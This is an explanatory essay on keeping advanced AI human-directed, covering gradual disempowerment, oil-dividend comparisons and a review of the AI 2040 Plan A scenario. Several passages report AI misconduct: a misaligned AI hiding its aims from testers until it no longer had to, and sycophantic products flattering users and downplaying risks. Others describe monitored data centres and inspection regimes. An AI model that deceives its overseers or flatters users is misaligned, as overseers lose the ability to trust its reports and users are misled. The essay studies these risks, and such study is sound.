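Another reader asks why the scenario's negotiators divide up the universe before their AI advisers have worked out what an ideal civilisation would look like. A co-author of the scenario replies that handing such questions to the AIs is basically the right approach, and that the team described a particular division to make the scenario more concrete. The co-author concedes that making AI good at philosophy may be very difficult. If the advisers aren't good at it, they could help people lock in a mistake.

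### When trade between values fails

Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025) consider bargains between people who will never agree on what is good. These bargains work only under certain conditions, and threats are one of the main ways they can fail.

A third group could threaten to use 10,000 units to create suffering unless the linear group gives it some of its 600,000 units. If the linear group considers each unit used this way 100 times as bad as a unit of its own resources is good, it would count the suffering as a loss of 1,000,000 units, which is more than everything it owns. It might therefore hand over nearly all its resources to prevent the suffering. Doing so would also encourage others to make threats.

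The larger the universe, the more damage someone could do with a small share of it. Trade helps when each side can offer something the other wants, but an extortionist can also use knowledge of what others care about to choose what to threaten. A universal ban on torture would remove the worst of these threats if someone could enforce it in every galaxy.

Some values can't be traded. A person who thinks slavery is intolerable wherever it occurs will not accept a thousand extra galaxies in exchange for allowing it in one. Compromise is also hard if each side hates what the other would do. If two groups value galaxies in proportion to their number, and each counts a galaxy it uses as +1 and a galaxy the other uses as −1, an equal split is worth zero to both, the same as an empty universe. They could gain only if each gave up the practices the other hates most.

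#### Enforcing agreements between galaxies

Distance makes even a popular agreement hard to keep. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who agree that each will use some resources for what the other values. Earl runs computers that produce pure happiness for Andy, and Andy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, the two kinds of computer might look the same. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before the news reached him.

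The proposed solution develops an idea from the AI 2040 supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would remain stronger than anything else in the colony the probe founded. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It could also enforce voluntary contracts, so Earl could trust Andy. Any new probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman.

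Local enforcement would have to prevent crimes because punishment would arrive far too late. Across billions of galaxies, even a very rare kind of disaster would happen somewhere. To prevent such disasters, the nightwatchman would need to monitor every large factory, and probably much of what people ran on their computers. If every settlement's nightwatchman were a copy of the same design, a single flaw could endanger all of them at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

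The rules themselves might be the greatest danger. If they were too strict and hard to change, they could permanently stop moral progress, as a legal code fixed in the Middle Ages would have done, but an ambitious group could rewrite easily changed rules and gain control of every colony. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nobody could then prevent a distant settlement from torturing its inhabitants.

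Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only these narrow rules. Developers can't yet give such guarantees even for a model in a test environment. If a country launched its probes before such guarantees were possible, it would have to send settlers either with no enforcement or with nightwatchmen that nobody could be sure of correcting.

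## Keeping people's shares secure when their work is no longer needed

People who live on a dividend would need some way to hold the payers to it, because the payments would last only while the payers had a reason to continue. A government that stopped supporting its people today would soon run short of taxpayers, soldiers and staff. If AI did nearly all the work and AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the government would lose very little by stopping.

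A seizure of power could end the payments overnight. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop depending on people. It doesn't require a coup, and it could happen even if every AI did what its principal wanted.

### How economies, cultures and states came to serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people keep large institutions working for them. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need human workers and human thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

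Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make food and houses because workers spend their wages on them. If AI does the work more cheaply, people have less to spend, and firms shift to making what other firms and governments buy, such as chips and electricity. This can happen even if nobody dislikes people. For example, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that once machines are better surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate is risking the patient's life.

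Cultures have also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. A group whose beliefs harmed its members too badly tended to shrink or lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud cites the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without eating, working or having children, so an ideology that was terrible for people could flourish among AI systems. People who spend much of their day talking to AI would then pick up some of those ideas.

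States have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because free, educated people with secure property made their countries rich and strong. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. A state that relied on AI for its revenue, administration and army could neglect its people without becoming less powerful.

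Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. Suppose a country taxes automated haulage to support displaced drivers. The haulage companies spend some of their profits on a campaign calling human driving reckless, and the public agrees because the machines are safer. Parliament bans human drivers, their union closes, and nobody is left to defend the payments when the companies ask for a tax cut.

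The same links could also protect people, because voters with a good income can pay for campaigns and elect a government that defends their income. Kulveit and colleagues think competition makes harm more likely, because a company or country that keeps people in jobs machines do better will fall behind one that doesn't.

### The comparison with oil income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare income from AI with income from oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that relies on income tax builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, has much less reason to build them.

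AI, like oil, takes enormous capital to develop, and a few companies and states are likely to control it. Drago and Laine expect AI's effects to be worse than oil's. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work, but AI doesn't run out. An oil state also still needs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and AI could do those jobs too.

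One proposal is to track where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied a share close to what oil supplies in those two countries, governments would depend much less on their people's work.

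Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, therefore wrongly includes Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

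Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. An autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to buy people's support with clinics and schools, while one who feels safe can keep the money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an automated state, which could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. On their account, people who lose their economic value need another source of leverage, and AI may weaken the threat of revolt that worked in Oman.

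### What research on the resource curse finds

Economists and political scientists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse, but they disagree about whether resources cause it. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and is associated with the outbreak of civil conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

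Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that many studies compare oil countries with other countries, which may have differed from them before anyone found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. They found no sign that relying more on resources made countries more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested a benefit.

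Andersen and Ross reply that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in developing countries. Oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely only after governments took over the industry. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the income. The same may be true of AI, where the income could make a government independent of its voters or a company independent of its government.

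Another problem is how to measure reliance on resources. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion from oil. In one, the rest of the economy produces $90 billion, so oil makes up 10% of output. In the other, war has reduced the rest of the economy to $10 billion, so oil makes up half. The second country looks cursed by oil, although the war did the damage. Research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, summarised in NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), supports this explanation. It found that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence on resources, while abundance of resources goes with faster growth and better institutions.

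The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the democracies where many leading AI companies are based, but bad news for people in autocracies and in democracies that are already weakening when the income arrives.

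### The records of Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and until 2016 a formula tied to the fund's returns set the amount. Low oil prices then left the state short of money, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of that year's payment. According to the Juneau Independent, the Alaska Supreme Court later ruled that the formula payments weren't mandatory. Legislators now choose an amount each year, although the formula is still in state law.

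The table's 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and its 2023 figures come from Juneau Empire's *This year’s PFD is a budget-balancing $1,304. Is this the new normal?*. The 2025 figures come from Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*, and the 2026 payment comes from the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

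| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Portion paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 | Less than 48% |
| 2023 | About $3,800 | About $1,300 | 34% |
| 2025 | About $3,900 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | More than $3,500 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | Less than 35% |

In 2025 a family of four received about $11,600 less than the formula provided for, although the fund was in good health. Fortune (2025) put its value at $83 billion. The Juneau Empire reports that the fund pays for 50–60% of the state's operations in an ordinary year, so residents got back much of the lost cash in public services, and the money did not go to a small elite.

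Voters have had some influence on the amount. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. The payment was $1,702 in 2024, an election year, and $1,000 the year after. But voters have not brought the formula back in ten years, even though the governor has proposed it in all eight of his budgets. Almost every voter receives the dividend, and most still have jobs and pay for other things the state needs. If a payment with that much support could shrink by two-thirds, ordinary law is weak protection for a payment that people live on.

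Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund and spends roughly the expected return, now about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget instead of paying citizens a dividend. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, so 3% was about $51 billion, or some $9,000 for each Norwegian. The 3% limit is a political guideline that parliament may exceed, as it did during the pandemic, but successive governments have mostly kept to it.

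Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and an active press long before it found oil in 1969. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised its finance ministry, therefore finds it hard to say how far other countries could follow its example. Norway also never stopped needing its workers, who still pay a large part of its taxes. Its record shows that a good government can manage a huge windfall for decades, but not what that government would do if its people had no work.

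### When all labour loses its value

If one industry collapses, its workers can move to another industry or country. They can also refuse to do work their government still needs. They would lose these options if AI did every job better and more cheaply, because no employer or army anywhere would need them.

Work is also shared more equally than wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that people can't accumulate brains as they do shares. A billionaire has one brain, like a nurse, but can own ten thousand times as much stock. Mistakes are also much harder to recover from when income comes from capital alone. A nurse who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone who lost all their shares after work had disappeared would have nothing to start again with.

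People might not notice the danger for a long time. Duvenaud expects the first years to be comfortable for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services. Trouble would begin once the machine economy grew so large that land or energy became scarce. Suppose a family's dividend grows by 3% a year after inflation, while the economy and land prices grow by 10%. If rent starts at 5% of the dividend and rises with land prices, it will take the whole dividend after about 46 years, even though the dividend will have nearly quadrupled.

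A government could prevent this by setting aside land for people, which would use very little compared with the resources available in space. Duvenaud replies that somebody must be able to promise this on everyone's behalf. He compares people to monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. If the city has one government that likes monkeys, it can protect the forest. Otherwise, each new neighbour has a reason to take the next piece of forest.

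### Voters, property owners and loyal AI

Voters could secure their shares before they lost the power to do so. If AI took most people's jobs, most voters would want the same thing, which is rare in politics. People who do no paid work can do very well out of elections, as pensioners already do. The change would also be gradual enough for people to notice. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that societies will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond.

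Duvenaud expects elections to matter less than this suggests. In highlights of his interview that Wilbin posted, he says every politician will promise to protect human jobs, but competition with other countries will leave them no workable way to do it. People whose only income is a basic income would have plenty of time to campaign for more of it. If the total is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss, so each group has a reason to want the others silenced. A government can tolerate protesters blocking roads when most people have to be at work, but it might crack down if 30% or 40% of the population were free to protest every day.

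Property law could also protect people's shares. Courts defend the savings of retired people, children and idle heirs, even though they don't have to be productive. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, proposes that AI systems own property too. He argues that they would then rely on the same courts and contracts as people do, so taking everything from humans would weaken a system that protected the AIs' own wealth. The interview also discusses a hard case for this view, nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers relied on a well-developed law of property among themselves yet took almost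 all the land of the Aboriginal people. A legal system can protect its members' property very well without protecting the people they exclude.

The last reply is that intent-aligned AI would look after its owner. It could invest their money as well as any AI could, warn them about laws that threatened their income, and explain events in terms they understood. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose power while truthful, superintelligent advisers were warning them. He thinks everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

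He also describes the most plausible way he can find for such advice to fail. In this scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who buy truthful AI make others uncomfortable, so most people dismiss their warnings. The AI systems never try to seize power, but they spend more and more of the world's resources on things that people don't value.

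Davidson's reply reassures presidents and large shareholders far more than anyone else. He agrees that states lose a reason to serve their citizens once they no longer need those citizens' work, and that wealth could become extremely concentrated. Someone who owns no shares and depends on a dividend would be as insecure in the future Davidson expects as in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

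### What happened to kings and aristocrats

Duvenaud answers the argument from ownership with two groups who once seemed to own everything. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats held the land, had political connections and knew many of the people building factories, but most of the new wealth went to others. Duvenaud thinks the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country became far richer. English kings once had great power and are now figureheads, although the government still collects taxes in the King's name. People might likewise own the machine economy in name only, without understanding it or deciding what it does.

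He sees an early example in the AI boom. When he gave the interview in August 2025, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, so ordinary people who were sure that AI would be the next big thing could not buy their shares directly. The rules on private investment excluded the public, though nobody had planned that.

The aristocrats lost influence, but many kept their estates, so their fate was milder than the argument needs. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. If people kept that much of what they own now, they could live very well. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those two, so the kings did not drift into irrelevance either. These examples suggest that legal ownership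 does not guarantee control, but they involved organised opponents who wanted the power for themselves, which is closer to an AI takeover than to a slow drift.

Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive story of how people would fail to keep at least a small income forever, but he argues that they would be very vulnerable. He estimates a 70–80% chance that most of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though this estimate also reflects his fear that a faster loss of control will follow the gradual one.

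### Attempts to model and measure disempowerment

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the argument as a chain of causes. Capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from jobs, and people without jobs cannot afford what they need to survive. No single actor intends the result or causes it alone, so a regulator cannot prevent it by stopping one developer. The paper concludes that much of the prevention has to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A secure income is therefore one of the main safeguards. The model doesn't estimate how likely each step is.

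*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios because they all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, since data centres need reliable power, chips from several countries and a government that keeps order, and mass unemployment could disrupt all of these. A disruption might give people time to win better terms, or give a frightened government a reason to restrict them.

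Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how much popular culture AI produces and AI's share of economic output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. Ownership statistics alone would miss the problem that worries Duvenaud, because a company whose human owner has not made a decision in ten years would still count as human-owned.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Duvenaud and colleagues studied a more personal kind of disempowerment. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The higher ratings fit Davidson's story about flattering products, but the study provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over their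 governments.

### Giving people leverage as well as income

People have leverage if they can withhold something others need or stop something others want. Work gives nearly everyone some leverage today, so the best time for people to demand another source of leverage is while employers still need them. *Position* similarly argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

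One option is to keep people's work needed for longer. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues similarly favour tool-like AI over autonomous agents, and would treat AI as a commons (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). This approach gives people more time, but it cannot last unless governments restrain the companies and countries that would profit from full automation. The remedies below would have to work even after people's labour had lost its value.

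#### Personal rights to compute

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. Compute would give people more leverage than cash because the machine economy cannot run without it. One person's share would be too small to matter, but people could pool theirs. If citizens held a fifth of a country's compute, withdrawing it would hurt companies much as a strike does.

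The right has to be to a percentage of all compute, because a fixed number of chips that began as 20% of the total would be about 0.6% after the total had doubled five times. Unless people also had some control over the machines, data centre operators could undo this remedy by closing people's accounts, whether by choice or on a government's orders. An early sign of failure would be operators giving citizens' computing jobs lower priority than those of large customers, or most people selling their shares of compute years in advance.

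Lawyers have proposed a related way to keep AI's resources in human ownership. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. The corporation would hold its own money and compute, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Profits and harm would then be easy to trace to a human owner. But Arbel and colleagues expect the corporation's goals to match those of its AI managers, so its owner could end up rather like Duvenaud's king.

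#### AI representatives loyal to each citizen

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would advocate for people and keep up with a fast-moving economy. A delegate could read every bill before parliament, tell its owner that clause 40 would halve their dividend, and find a million other people who would object. Delegates would be most useful for organising people who have little time or knowledge and can no longer exert pressure by striking.

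The developer could end AI representatives' loyalty to their owners with a single update, and the government could do so by restricting what civilian AI may help with. Duvenaud expects states to want such limits. Everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help terrorists, but a government might also object to AI that was very good at organising protests. If it restricted that too, officials would have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a weaker version. Testers could check for this by regularly asking the public models to plan two lawful campaigns, one supporting the government and one opposing it. If the second plan got noticeably worse after an update, the representatives would no longer be loyal to their owners.

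Even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to agree with one another. Duvenaud compares the problem to the First World War, which many people saw coming but nobody managed to prevent. Better advice helps each side understand the danger but may also help it bargain harder.

#### Constitutional protection of dividends

Alaska's constitution offers some evidence for this remedy. It requires the state to save part of its oil income and forbids legislators to spend the fund's principal, and they have obeyed. But only an ordinary law protected the dividend, and they cut it. A national constitution could promise people a fixed share of AI profits or of national output. A fixed sum would not be enough, because a dividend that began at 10% of output and rose only with prices would fall to about 1.5% of output after twenty years of 10% growth.

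A constitutional guarantee would have drawbacks. If Alaska had put its dividend formula in the constitution, it would have had to close its budget gap by raising taxes or cutting services such as schools. The constitution would also have to define who counts as a recipient. Duvenaud notes that a generous payment for every new person would eventually require limits on family size, and the problem would be much worse if people could copy their minds into computers and claim a payment for each copy.

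A large enough majority could amend the constitution, and judges could interpret the promise narrowly. A government that controlled an automated police force could ignore the judges. The first sign of trouble would probably be small, such as an emergency suspension described as temporary, or a new rule that excluded an unpopular group. Since nearly everyone would receive the same payment, a cut for one group should alarm the rest, but if the total is fixed, the cut would also slightly increase their own payments.

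#### Offices kept for humans

The law could also reserve some positions for people, such as judges, legislators, jurors and the officers who authorise the use of force. They could refuse an order to stop the payments, as soldiers and officials can refuse a usurper today. Davidson warns against taking this too far, because he thinks well-aligned AI would make better decisions than people in most jobs. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make important ones. His objection is a good reason to reserve only a few offices, mainly those that control weapons, elections and changes to the constitution, where the ability to refuse matters more than skill.

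Legislators could abolish these offices or add exceptions for urgent decisions. The office-holders could also undo the protection by approving whatever their AI advisers recommended. Duvenaud expects politicians to become something like a channel for their AI, with good results at first. A judge who signed 400 rulings in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, too little time to decide them independently. Courts could publish how long judges spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's draft. If rejections fell almost to zero, either the drafts had become excellent or the judges had stopped reading them. The court could find out which by occasionally including a draft with a serious mistake.

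## A complete scenario tested: AI 2040 Plan A

Most proposals for human-directed AI deal with one problem at a time, such as coups or lost wages. *AI 2040: Plan A* follows one imagined world through all of these problems, year by year. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it and published it in July 2026. The AI Futures Project describes it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen".

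Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that its American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but American and Chinese action delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

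| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Governments halt large-scale AI research for about six months |
| 2030 | The inspection system is ready |
| Early 2030s | The United States and China raise a shared limit on AI capability in step |
| 2033 | A citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 per person |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
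| About 2040 | AI takes charge of the most dangerous powers, and superintelligence follows |

### The deal with China

In the scenario, Washington has concluded by the late 2020s that it can't control AI while companies and countries are racing. It also fears that slowing down alone would let China overtake the United States, so the president proposes joint rules. China agrees, partly because it has the same worries and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie is attractive. In the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong, one reader objects that this treats China as a single person, when Xi Jinping and his circle might lose power under a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich. Another reader replies that those leaders would be in much greater danger if the United States won the race.

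Each government can check that the other is complying, so neither has to rely on trust. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because very few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. They also find the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. The largest data centres are too big to hide, and investigators trace the remaining chips through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they would find 98.5% of existing chips.

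Kokotajlo gave a similar figure in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. He thinks about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Engineers would need one or two years to get that equipment ready.

The plan assumes that China hides as many chips as it can. Its secret project would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) when the world had the equivalent of 200 million. This fits the 98.5% estimate. If China still held 15% of the world's AI compute, as it did in 2025, it would have the equivalent of 30 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is 450,000. About half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so the secret project would have one two-hundredth as much research compute as the open projects. The team estimates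 that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though it would need less time if it could copy the open projects' best methods.

### Shared research and a rising limit on capability

Copying would be easy, because the plan makes nearly all AI research public, a policy called total research transparency. According to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, companies would still own their data centres but would keep those that develop new models separate from those that serve customers. Anyone could ask to see the code, instructions and written reasoning from the development centres, or pay to run experiments on unfinished models. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Most customers could keep their conversations private, but using AI for dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would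 require keeping records.

The main purpose of publication is to improve regulation. Officials who want to know whether a model is safe currently have to rely on the company's own employees, who have a reason to say it is. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check it for mistakes. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company that invented a dangerous but powerful technique would have to share it with its competitors immediately.

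The drawback is that secret projects would learn from the published research too. The supplement roughly estimates that 67% of new methods would leak under this system. That would fall to 47% if governments released only redacted reports, and to 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites that they couldn't leave. Plan A accepts the 67% figure because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects.

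From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a limit that both countries raise at the same time, and everyone in the world can use the results. Regulators steer companies towards using more chips rather than better methods, because inspectors can count chips and armies can destroy them. Kokotajlo wants the progress to be reversible because, if the deal collapsed after years of building and the chips were still there, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

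The plan would put American data centres within China's reach, in places such as Mongolia, to make the threat of destruction credible. One reader points out that Mongolia's whole electricity grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project replies that AI data centres will need new power stations wherever they are, so companies may as well build them in Mongolia.

### The dividend and the cap on growth

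In the mid-2030s, both countries stop advancing AI at about the level of top human experts and put millions to billions of AIs to work on alignment, medicine and other work. The plan relies mainly on keeping these AIs in secure, closely monitored data centres, because nobody yet knows whether they are fully aligned. Alexander describes this stage as lasting about ten years, although the scenario's dates leave only about five before the handover.

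The AIs soon take most office jobs. Employment in the scenario falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% in 2037, and the citizen's dividend replaces wages. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. But countries have agreed to let their economies double only once a year. Two years of growth at that limit would raise the dividend to $100,000, so the remaining factor of 16 must come from somewhere else.

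Much of the dividend's growth seems to come from falling prices. According to Alexander, the plan ties the dividend to compute because most other goods become extremely cheap, and the dollar amounts are adjusted for that deflation. Invented rates can show one way the figures could fit. Suppose compute production doubles every year, each person receives a fixed share of it, and a unit of compute buys four times as many other goods each year. After two years, each person has four times as much compute and each unit buys 16 times as much, so the dividend buys 64 times as many goods. The government could also be paying out a larger share of the country's income than when the dividend began.

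The $1.6 million is therefore a measure of what people could buy, mainly things that AI and robots make cheaply. It would not make a house by the sea 64 times easier to afford, because robots can't add coastline. For 342 million Americans, the total is about $547 trillion a year, more than four times what the whole world produces now. If statisticians counted all the extra goods, they would probably find that the economy had more than doubled each year. The cap makes most sense as a limit on compute, which governments control by issuing a fixed number of permits that companies can trade.

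The cap is also meant to keep the peace. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of their sizes would grow by 25% a year, or about 9.3-fold over ten years, and the richer country could easily crush the poorer one. A cap of one doubling a year limits the leader but doesn't help a country that can't keep up. If China grew by only 80% a year while the United States doubled, the ratio would still grow almost threefold over ten years. The plan also confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the countries monitor, partly so that nobody can use research on a cure for cancer as cover for making a biological weapon.

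### What AI takes over around 2040

In the scenario, researchers become very certain around 2040 that the AIs are fully aligned, and governments then give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous powers. An American president or Chinese leader still makes ordinary decisions, but if either tries to stage a coup or launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI that controls the weapons refuses. AI 2040 Plan A argues that by then the main remaining dangers come from people, who might break the deal, hide a project or start a war.

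In the scenario, the AIs build superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander says the timing is only to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

Like Tegmark's gatekeeper, this arrangement is only partly human-directed unless people can take the weapons back. But then a usurper might be able to take them too. If people can't take them back, a mistake in how the AI defines a coup could be permanent. The plan aims to reduce that risk by replacing today's AI with a more mathematical kind that researchers could prove is aligned, or at least corrigible.

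### The five tests

The table applies five tests to the plan, before and after the handover.

| Test | From the deal until about 2040 | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| What ties the AI to human purposes? | A limit on its capability, with close supervision | Alignment that researchers have checked and, ideally, proved |
| Who instructs it? | Customers and companies, under their own governments' rules | The same people, except over the most dangerous weapons |
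| What stops them from seizing power? | Public research, rival developers and foreign inspectors | AI that refuses to take part in a coup |
| Who is paid? | Citizens, plus other countries that follow the rules | The same people, with resources in space to divide as well |
| What keeps the payments coming? | Voters with good AI advice | Governments, which still set policy |

#### What ties the AI to human purposes

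The plan requires the AIs to do honest research, but they don't need to have good values at first. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so developers can't find every failure by testing. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year, but that work would be of little use if the AIs were misleading the people who checked it. Alexander calls this a bootstrapping problem. The plan would make the AIs trustworthy enough for alignment research before relying on them for most of it.

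One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion doesn't believe that people could still choose whether to hand over power after ten years among millions of human-level AIs. The reply is that governments could pause at a lower level if the safeguards stopped working sooner, and wait longer if alignment proved harder. AI 2040 Plan A allows an indefinite wait, but it also argues that the deal probably wouldn't survive one. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. If alignment took 40 years, the plan would need the treaty to last longer than Plan A predicts.

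#### Who instructs the AI

Under the plan, no single party directs advanced AI. Companies in several countries offer similar AI, customers choose between them, and each government regulates its own companies while other governments monitor them. This is a good answer to the question of which country should be in charge.

Plan A says much less about who should be in charge within a country. Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that regulates Chinese AI. Towards the end of the pause, each country either gives its AIs its own values or leaves this to companies and individuals, and the AIs settle any conflicts by bargaining. An autocrat could use this to make the regime's values permanent. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* suggests that people whose government used AI for propaganda might get the truth from foreign models, but a government that controls the internet could block those models.

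#### What stops its principals from seizing power

The plan is strongest here. A company executive could hardly give a model a hidden loyalty while American and Chinese monitors recorded every step of its training and published the record. A president would have the same difficulty, unless the two governments agreed to keep the secret. Rival companies, courts and legislators would also have AI of similar quality.

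But publication doesn't give the public control of the AI. According to the supplement, hard power in a crisis today would lie with the companies and governments that run the AI, whatever they had promised users. If a president openly ordered troops into the data centres, everyone would know, but somebody would still have to stop the troops. In the scenario, humans have to do this until 2040, and by then very few people outside government have jobs in which they could refuse to cooperate.

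#### Who is paid

Every citizen receives the dividend, and Kokotajlo expects people to feel "incredibly wealthy" as robots build new homes and goods become cheap. The plan also promises other countries a share of the wealth but doesn't specify its size. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and the average person's real wealth rises by the same amount. That growth fits the cap, since it amounts to between seven and eight doublings in ten years. But the average can rise 200-fold while most people gain far less, so people in poor countries would need to know their share.

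#### What keeps the payments coming

The dividend is the weakest part of Plan A. One reader asks whether the American government could decide to spend the money on something else. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the money comes from the capped AI economy, which would put the government in the position of an oil state. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even if the rest of the plan worked.

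The plan relies on voters and politicians having AI advisers good enough to warn them about bad policies. Those warnings might well protect the dividend while elections are fair and voters pay attention, but Alaska's voters haven't managed to protect their oil dividend. The AI that guards the weapons after 2040 wouldn't necessarily help, because the plan leaves policy decisions to people, including a decision to cut the dividend by an ordinary vote.

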